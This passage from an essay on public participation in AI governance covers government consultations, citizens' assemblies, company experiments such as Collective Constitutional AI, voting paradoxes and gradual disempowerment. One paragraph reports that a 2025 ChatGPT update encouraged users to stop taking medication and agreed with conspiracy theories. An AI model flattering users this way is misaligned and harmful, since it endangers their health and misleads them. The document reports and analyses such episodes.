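These cases are well known, and people tend to remember campaigns that won. For every boycott that made a company rewrite a contract, dozens may have failed unnoticed, including some by people who controlled something valuable. The pattern also leaves out slower effects. For example, a petition cannot stop a company from training a model, but a legislator may respond to it by proposing a law that would.

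Frontier companies depend heavily on a few thousand researchers they could not quickly replace. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but they asked the government to act and did not threaten to stop work.

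## When the public is asked: consultations, assemblies and company experiments

Marchers and plaintiffs demand a say that nobody has offered them. Sometimes, though, a government or an AI company asks people what they think. To describe how much of the decision it is handing over, practitioners often use a five-step scale from the International Association for Public Participation. As IAP2 (2022) explains, each step comes with a promise to the public. In short, they are:

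- *Inform*: we will keep you informed.
- *Consult*: we will listen to your concerns and tell you how your input influenced the decision.
- *Involve*: we will work with you so that the options directly reflect your concerns.
- *Collaborate*: we will follow your recommendations as far as possible.
- *Empower*: we will implement what you decide.

In Ireland, an assembly of 99 residents chosen by lot recommended changing the law on abortion. Its recommendation was only advisory, but in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a binding referendum.

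IAP2 considers every level legitimate, depending on the organiser's goals, time and resources and on how much people care about the decision, so a higher level isn't always better. We can therefore judge any exercise by whether the organiser kept its promise and whether that promise was large enough for what was at stake.

### Three governments ask for comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States consulted the public about AI. They listed everyone whose response was public and sorted these respondents by how they described themselves. They also checked how widely each government advertised its consultation, what background material it offered, and whether it could show that it had used the answers.

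| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A national plan for ethical AI | Models with open weights |
| Open for | Two months in 2023 | About a week in 2024 | Five weeks in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |

That is roughly one response for every 50,000 people in Australia, 700,000 in Colombia and 1 million in the United States. Colombia's science ministry posted the call on social media only five days before the deadline, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft plan. The American agency promoted its consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal. The consultation asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

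Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not indicate any changes. In the United States, the head of the agency said it had "listened to concerns" without saying what they were.

Australia did more by also holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, with about 550 participants in all, and publishing an account of what it heard. After submissions called for specialist oversight, it set up a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards.

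Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was "responsive", a step they added to the scale. This seems a little harsh on Australia, which largely kept the promise attached to *consult*, to tell people how their input influenced the decision. The other two governments did not. Still, an advisory group that lasted until September 2024 is a small result.

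The low numbers matter less than they might seem to. Even if a million people had commented, most would still have been people who follow AI policy and have time to write about it. A government would learn more about what the country thinks from a thousand people chosen at random, which is the idea behind a citizens' assembly.

### Twelve people in London

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents chosen by lot to make recommendations on an issue. A small one is often called a panel or a jury. The organisers usually send invitations to random addresses or telephone numbers. Most people don't reply, and those who do may be older or better educated than average, so the organisers draw members at random from those who reply, in proportions that match the population. Members then hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups with a trained facilitator, and agree on recommendations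 or vote on them.

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, mostly for governments, companies and researchers. Connected by Data, a non-profit group, organised a People's Panel on AI to run alongside it. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) reports that the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in selection by lot, chose 12 people. They attended the AI Fringe, a separate series of events. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes a day when they attended sessions about AI and work, watched recordings from the summit's closing session and heard from a panel of experts.

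*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the recommendations the panel made at the end of the week. The panel wanted a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of poorer countries. It also wanted citizens to have a role in how Britain governs AI.

Twelve people can study a subject closely, but they can't represent a country's range of opinion. Suppose one person in ten holds a particular view. The chance that a random group of 12 includes nobody who holds it is

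0.9¹² ≈ 28%

In a random group of several hundred, the chance is practically zero.

Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported that a write-up of an event on AI and climate change had mentioned the panel, and asked readers to share any other uses of the panel's work. The AI Fringe gave the panel a chapter in its own report. In September 2024 Connected by Data helped to publish options for a global citizens' assembly on AI, which takes up part of the panel's first recommendation. But the organisers had no power to create a global governing body, and the people at the summit who had that power had not commissioned the panel.

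### Taiwan's assembly

In Taiwan, the government itself was an organiser. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, explains that the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received thousands of valid replies. From these it selected 447 people who matched the population by gender, education, occupation and where they lived. This matching can't correct for everything, because people who care about online fraud may be more likely to answer a text about it, whatever their education.

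On 23 March 2024 the participants met online in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* says they discussed how to use AI against false information and faked media. One question was whether to rely more on large platforms to regulate themselves.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* calls the participants everyday citizens, but on another page the ministry includes experts and digital professionals among the 450 people it invited. The difference matters because a professional may work for a company with an interest in the result.

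The organisers measured opinions before and after the discussion. *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a page of notes quoting the ministry's results, gives some of the changes. Support for heavily fining large platforms that harm the quality of information by misusing AI fell from 89.9% to 85.5%, and the share who thought platforms should bear the main responsibility fell from 88.5% to 85.3%. Discussion made people slightly less demanding, but an ordinary poll would have given the government nearly the same results on these two questions. An assembly adds more when discussion changes people's minds or produces ideas the organisers did not have.

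The assembly was meant to help set standards for evaluating AI, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation. Broader action followed in May, when a new digital minister promised a platform within three months where people could report suspected online fraud, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify who is behind an advertisement and lets the government fine those that do not.

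The law resembles what the participants wanted, but we can't tell how much difference the assembly made. About nine in ten participants wanted fines before they discussed anything, and fraudulent advertisements were already a political problem, so legislators had good reasons to act anyway.

### Anthropic trains a model on the public's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write rules for a language model. They used a method called *Constitutional AI*. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. The developers then train the model on those judgements. Anthropic normally chose the principles itself.

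For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

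The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and incomprehensible statements, along with those they could not put into practice by changing the constitution, such as the statement that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

A simple majority vote would have let a large group outvote a smaller one on everything. Software therefore sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

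score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, almost 79% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so only the second statement would have been included.

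*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) fairly objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Twenty people who shared an unusual need but were scattered across both groups could not have blocked anything.

Next, the researchers merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's.

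About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI easy to use, including for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, such as disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

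These results show that a company can use public rules without making its model worse. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed those rules, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but it did not switch its products to the public's version.

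### OpenAI compares its rules with people's preferences

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) described another study that August, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English-reading people living in 19 countries. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

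OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. If the figure counts agreement on pairs of responses, somebody ranking at random would score about 50%. OpenAI also chose the requests, and it acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model read the rules. Some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

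Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change made clear that OpenAI's models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. OpenAI called such changes clarifications. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes two requests that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

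OpenAI may have been right both times. Participants considered one request at a time, and somebody who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored message might object to ten million of them. But OpenAI could have asked them about sending messages at that scale. It acknowledges that it never took its final proposals back to the participants, and it said in advance that it was less likely to change its higher-priority rules.

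Later projects have reached more people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset that Meta built from the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. A larger sample gives a company a better idea of what people want but doesn't oblige the company to act on it.

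### When majorities go in a circle

Even a company that wanted to obey the public could find that the public had no single preference. For example, three people might have to decide whether a chatbot should give an opinion, set out both sides or decline to answer when someone asks if eating meat is wrong.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Opinion | Both sides | Decline |
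| **Ben** | Both sides | Decline | Opinion |
| **Carla** | Decline | Opinion | Both sides |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. Carla, for example, thinks chatbots should stay out of moral questions, but should be frank if they do answer. Yet Ana and Carla prefer giving an opinion to presenting both sides, Ana and Ben prefer presenting both sides to declining, and Ben and Carla prefer declining to giving an opinion. So whichever option the chatbot uses, a majority would prefer a different one.

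Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, even if everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. If the group first votes between giving an opinion and presenting both sides, giving an opinion wins and then loses to declining. If it first votes between presenting both sides and declining, presenting both sides wins and then loses to giving an opinion.

A common way of training models hides the problem. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of responses, then use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to give each response a single score. But no set of scores can rank giving an opinion above presenting both sides, presenting both sides above declining, and declining above giving an opinion. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the formula gives all three responses the same score, as if people had no preference, even though they favored one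 response two to one in every pair.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that companies that train a single model for everyone rely on an "illusion of consensus". Yet Huang and colleagues found little division: a typical statement split voters about as much as a seven-to-one vote would. Both can be true because people can agree that a chatbot should be helpful and harmless, but disagree about what it should do when it can't be both.

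*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* suggests that developers could adapt responses to each user. That would solve the problem for Ana, Ben and Carla, who could each have the chatbot they prefer. It would not help people decide whether a chatbot should assist with hacking, because hacking harms people other than the user.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences. They want developers to choose a voting method openly and test what it does, although this can't eliminate circular majorities. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees about how its method behaves.

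One of Bachmann and colleagues' tests is whether people ever get a worse result by stating their preferences than by keeping quiet. Another compares a system's results with and without public input, and the system fails if everyone prefers the result without it. The researchers suggest counting how often a system fails such tests, since no large AI system will pass every time.

They also match voting methods to decisions. Suppose five people each name the highest error rate they would accept from an AI system that screens job applications, and they answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%. The average is 6% and the median, or middle answer, is 3%. If the fifth person exaggerates and says 90%, the average rises to 20% but the median stays at 3%. Using the median therefore gives people less reason to exaggerate.

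Their most ambitious proposal is to let the public influence eight stages of development, beginning with the decision whether to build the system at all. Later stages include choosing the training data and deciding whether the system is good enough to release. They leave open who should take part in each decision and how people without technical knowledge could form a view. They also warn that developers can easily use technical requirements as a reason to disregard the public.

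### The charge of token participation

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about only one of those eight stages, the fine-tuning that shapes how a finished model behaves. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but neither company's exercise gave participants a way to slow it down.

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, bring together several criticisms of such exercises. Some researchers warn of "participation washing", in which a company takes people's time and ideas without giving them any power. Others have found that developers usually involve the public late, after making the main decisions, and that most projects only inform or consult people. The exercises described above mostly fit that pattern:

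| Exercise | What changed | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Australian consultation | Government set up a temporary expert group | Consult |
| Colombian consultation | Nothing the government could point to | Inform, and part of consult |
| US consultation | Nothing the government could point to | Inform, and part of consult |
| UK People's Panel | Organisers developed one of its ideas | None promised by the government |
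| Taiwanese assembly | Similar measures followed, perhaps for other reasons | Consult, possibly involve |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Public rules shaped an experimental model; Claude gained one principle | Collaborate for the experiment, consult for Claude |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI clarified some of its rules | Consult |

None reached *empower*. The danger is that a company will use a small exercise to claim public approval for much larger decisions. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how polite its chatbot should be, then tells legislators that the public helped design it. The statement is true, but those people may not have wanted the developer to build the model.

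The organisers reply that limited participation is better than leaving every decision to a small group. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies argue that decisions about using AI at work and in communities must include everyone, and they present the People's Panel as a step towards that. Huang and colleagues published their data and listed the judgements they made so that others could criticise and improve the method. OpenAI calls its work an early experiment and admits that automating so much of the process may make it less legitimate.

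There is also a practical reason for starting small. Elmqvist and colleagues, who want far more public participation, accept that no community project can overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models. They focus on systems that people build with those models for places such as schools and farms, where users know things developers don't.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls the exercises worthless, since a clearer rule or a less biased model is a real benefit. It responds less well to the criticism that they don't address the big decisions. Cost may be why a community can't train a frontier model, but a company could still ask an assembly whether to release one.

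To avoid the charge, an organiser could say beforehand which decision is open and what answer would change it, then respond publicly to every recommendation. OpenAI did part of this when it explained why it had turned down popular requests. In IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution*, practitioners who had discussed the participation scale also asked for stronger promises to the public.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think these exercises also end too early. They argue that the public should be able to object to an AI system after its release, just as people in a democracy can withdraw their consent after an election. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. Users complained loudly online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a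 week after its release.

But that fault affected many people and was easy to mock on social media. Dai and colleagues want a permanent system that collects individual reports and looks for patterns, as American health agencies do with side effects from vaccines. It could reveal faults that harm only a few users or attract little attention online. Someone would still have to act on the reports, and if the company ran the system itself, it could ignore them.

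## Whether the public should have more influence, and could keep it

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI, but they rarely mean that the public will get a vote. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase:

- *Use*: more people can use AI, because it is cheap, free or easy to operate.
- *Development*: more people can help to build it. For example, over 1,000 volunteers around the world developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
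- *Profits*, or benefits more broadly: more people share in what AI earns. A company could promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever passed 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year.
- *Governance*: more people influence decisions about whether to build AI, how to use it and whom to share it with.

Democratic use of AI can conflict with democratic governance. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but a criminal could adapt it to find new poisons. If the public wanted only licensed researchers to have it, democratic governance would mean that fewer people could use it. Seger and colleagues put governance first, because wider access is good only if it matches what the people affected want.

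Stability AI, whose motto was "AI by the people, for the people", let anyone download and alter its image generator, Stable Diffusion. This let more people use and develop the model, but one company had made the decision for everyone. Such decisions are also hard to reverse. Meta at first gave only approved researchers the numbers that make up its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked them a week later, and nobody can recall the copies people downloaded.

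*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls democratic control of large models illusory because designing and producing them takes so much technology, energy and organisation. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. But people can control a technology they can't operate themselves. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station, and it has never run.

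### Reasons to give the public more say

Most people think they should have a say in serious risks that others impose on them. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would clearly help. No company could get consent from each of the eight billion people an AI catastrophe might kill, because someone would always refuse. Consent therefore has to be collective, for example through a law that an elected parliament passes.

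This argument is much weaker for trivial decisions. In an interview with Naismith in *Democratizing AI*, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project says nobody needs democratic input on the design of a spreadsheet. She thinks such input matters far more when a technology is transformative.

Outsiders may also catch mistakes that insiders miss. Siu (2025) argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* that competition, haste and blind spots lead even well-intentioned companies to make mistakes when they decide alone. Seger and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which followed a series of cost-cutting decisions at BP.

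In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a larger group makes better decisions. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judges it independently. A majority of three people is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%

and a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time. The benefit also shrinks if everyone has read the same misleading article. Adding people therefore helps when they know something relevant and don't all make the same mistake. A frontier company's staff know far more about its models than the public does, but many of them have similar training and own shares in the same firm.

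The third argument for public influence holds even if that influence doesn't improve decisions. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as people's acceptance that a decision was fair and well considered, even if they disagree with it. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives and they have no such power in return. On this view, a company could dominate people even while making them richer.

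Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Members did not see the division as fairer when the algorithm was explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the division. Even so, 80% of the groups changed nothing. This may show that people value being heard, or only that they checked the division and found it good. The result also suggests how a company could make people feel better about a decision without giving up any control over it.

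### Reasons to be careful

AI is technical and changes quickly. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes parliaments and regulators as struggling with technologies that advance faster than the law. A citizens' assembly that takes six months may report on a model that its developer has already replaced.

Siddarth accepts that it would be unrealistic to ask a passer-by how to evaluate a particular model. She wants the public to decide questions of value and trustworthy intermediaries to handle the rest. An article from Publix, a German centre for journalism, similarly argues that good decisions about AI need more than technical expertise. Siddarth's division of work is sensible but can be hard to apply. How much risk of catastrophe to accept is a question of value, but the answer depends on the size of the risk and the benefits,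 which experts dispute. The public could still set a limit in advance and leave regulators to apply it to each model, much as legislators set speed limits and leave the police to enforce them.

Majorities can also be wrong, or can be right about their own interests and harm other people. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's "true" values and pressures minorities to go along with them. For example, if most voters found AI companions distasteful and banned them, a few severely disabled people could lose the company they relied on. Democracies usually protect minorities with rights that a simple majority cannot remove, and rules about AI would need to include the same protection.

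Local control raises a different problem. Imagine a power line that would benefit a whole country but has to cross 20 counties, each of which can refuse it. If each county has a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Even if nearly every county is reasonable, the line will probably not be built. A national decision with compensation for the people along the route would avoid this, but it would also take away the one kind of influence over AI that many residents have found effective.

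Rivals abroad may not wait while a democracy consults its citizens. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, as in the example of two companies that both race, but it applies equally whether the public, a president or a chief executive chooses the slowdown. It is a reason to seek an agreement with other countries, and it does little to settle who should decide at home.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

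1. AI does not need democratic approval of its own.
2. New procedures would overlap with institutions that already exist.
3. Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It has moral blind spots and creates problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

Himmelreich argues that AI always works inside some institution, such as a welfare office, and that the institution, rather than the AI, needs democratic approval. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not have such a large effect on people's lives without their algorithms. They also point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants developed algorithms without any policy decision by politicians, so having an elected council did not give residents a say.

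The third objection is harder to answer. The people AI harms most are often those with the least time and money for meetings, so the people who attend may not be the ones most affected. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. That would help, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't help people who are too ill to take part.

Himmelreich would instead make the existing administration more democratic. In the United States, this could mean publishing the framework for testing frontier models and having Congress vote on it, which would probably do more for the public than another company survey. His approach offers less where no public institution makes the decision, as when a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one. A law would first have to give an institution power over that decision. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for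 the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but consider eight common arguments against it misconceptions.

### Would more people make AI safer?

Even if human choices are the main danger from AI, involving more people in those choices could help protect us, depending on what those people are able to do.

Suppose 100 people each have the power to release a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of using it recklessly. The chance that at least one of them does so is

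1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that a release needs the agreement of three officials, each of whom has a 1% chance of agreeing recklessly. If they judge independently, the chance that all three do so is

0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000

Democratising the use of a model that can design weapons increases the danger because it gives more people the power to act alone. Democratic governance can reduce the danger by giving more people the power to refuse.

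Real officials are never fully independent. If all three belong to the same party or fear the same rival, the risk may be much closer to 1% than to one in a million. Voters can also all make the same mistake, and they have sometimes elected leaders who later abolished elections. Shared power works best when the people who share it have different interests and can't easily dismiss each other.

Requiring agreement also blocks good decisions. If each of the three officials has a 90% chance of approving a useful model, all three approve it only about 73% of the time. In an emergency, waiting for three signatures to switch something off could be disastrous. It therefore makes sense to require many people's agreement to start something dangerous and only a few people's to stop it. The US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market quickly, with only a letter, but outsiders could not check its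 reasons. Such orders could be set to expire after two weeks unless a court or legislature confirmed them.

Another reply to the objection is that the public bears costs that decision-makers do not. Suppose a company would earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model before it finished testing, with a 1% chance of an accident that cost other people $1 trillion. The company could pay at most $200 billion in compensation before going bankrupt. The expected results are

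company: 5 − 1% × 200 = a gain of $3 billion

everyone else: 1% × (1,000 − 200) = a loss of $8 billion

The company has a reason to go ahead, and the public has a reason to stop it unless the earlier release is worth more than $8 billion to them. Suing the company afterwards would not solve the problem, because it cannot pay more than it has.

This reply is stronger for lost jobs, or for a war that other people have to fight, than for extinction, which would kill the executives too. Even when the risk is extinction, though, the executives would collect far more of the gains than the public if all went well, and people who choose to run AI companies may be more optimistic than most. But voters can also harm people who have no vote, such as the families in Minab. If being harmed by a decision entitles people to a say in it, many of the people entitled to one live abroad, and no national election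 can give it to them.

### Why governments and companies have needed people

Even if the public should have more influence, it may be about to lose some of what it has. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that votes are only part of the reason why governments and economies serve people fairly well. Governments and companies also cannot function without people's work and cooperation. AI could change that in roughly four steps:

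1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most kinds of work.
2. Companies and countries that replace people do better than those that don't, so the others follow.
3. Governments and companies depend less on people, and have less reason to look after them.
4. People have less money and bargaining power with which to reverse the change.

In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, and soldiers and police officers who are willing to obey. Soldiers could lose their power to refuse orders through a deliberate plot, as in an AI-enabled coup, or through gradual disempowerment, in which a series of ministers each make a reasonable decision to buy a better machine.

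The public could lose its influence even while elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until voters can no longer understand the laws well enough to criticise them. People might live more comfortably than before and hardly notice the loss of influence. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford to live.

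Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on the third step. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people produce taxes or profits, and because people can threaten those organisations' hold on power. If AI earns the money instead, the first reason disappears.

Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 in revenue from people's work and spending, and spends 12 on schools. Without schools, the revenue from people would eventually fall by a quarter:

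80 × 1/4 = 20

Closing the schools would save the government 12 but lose it 20 in revenue. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and people supplied only 20, closing the schools would still save 12 but lose only 5. Parents would want teachers as much as ever, but a government that cared only about its budget would have no reason to pay teachers.

The theory is named after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and slower growth than countries with more varied economies. Rulers who can sell oil have less need of a healthy, educated population. But not every resource-rich country fits this pattern. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial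 Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences partly by the threat of revolt, which can lead even an autocrat to build hospitals. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat would work against a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones. They add that oil's owners have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, whereas AI keeps improving.

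### Votes, shares and oil money

Pensioners are evidence against this theory. Most no longer work or fight, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people the economy does not need.

But officials and soldiers have to enforce the result of a vote, and machines that replaced them might obey a president who had lost. Workers today also have a reason to support pensions, because they expect to receive them, and nobody knows how generous a government would be if almost everyone depended on it.

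People might instead keep their influence by owning part of the AI economy. The poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's shares, so ownership would have to spread much more widely. Even that may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

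A government could own the shares for everyone. Norway's public fund, which invests the country's oil income, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that such schemes move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens productive. If citizens depend on government payments instead, they have to keep the government's goodwill.

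Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, is a small example of how voters can struggle to protect a public benefit. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's highest court later ruled that he could. In 2018 voters elected a candidate who promised to restore it in full, but most dividends since then have still been smaller than the old formula would have given.

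Norway is the best evidence that a democracy can survive on income it does not get from its people. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. This is encouraging for countries with strong institutions, but oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Democracy has not yet been tested in a country that needs its people for none of these.

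The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots remain clumsy or expensive, electricians and nurses will keep their bargaining power long after programmers have lost theirs. Drago and Laine themselves expect robotics to arrive later than AI that can do office work.

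If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people have a reason to secure stronger rights soon, while governments and companies still need people. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of property and taxing AI revenue more heavily. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would try to evade them and countries without them might grow faster. They also doubt that direct democracy would be enough, since AI may shape what voters believe, and they say nobody has a plausible concrete plan.

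Drago and Laine want to develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and to put it in ordinary people's hands. This democratisation of use carries the danger that some people will misuse the AI, so they also want better defences against disasters such as engineered pandemics.

### What the job market shows so far

Drago and Laine predict that companies will first hire fewer junior staff, which is easier than dismissing people, and will replace more senior workers later. Some evidence fits the first stage. Buteau, in *AI can drain the expert pipeline before anyone notices*, describes Stanford research on American payrolls from October 2022 to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 and grew by more than 8% among those aged 35 to 49. In August 2026, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread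 Displacement", the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

A relative decline does not tell us how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people. One grows to 125 and the other stays at 100. The second is now

1 − 100 ÷ 125 = 20%

below the first, although nobody in it has lost a job.

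AI may not be the only cause either. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was affecting them.

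To test whether people are losing political influence, it would be better to look at how much governments depend on them for money than at how many jobs AI destroys. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If the OECD figure rose steadily towards the Saudi one while spending on schools and health fell, Drago and Laine's theory would look much stronger. Even clear proof that AI was destroying jobs would not show that people were losing influence, because a 23-year-old who cannot find work as a programmer can still vote, and may pay taxes from another job.

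The decline in junior hiring could weaken human control of AI more directly. Buteau points out that a person who reviews an AI's work may lack the knowledge or confidence to challenge it. People usually gain both in junior jobs. If companies stop training beginners, they may run short of experts who can tell when an AI is wrong, long before any government can do without taxpayers.
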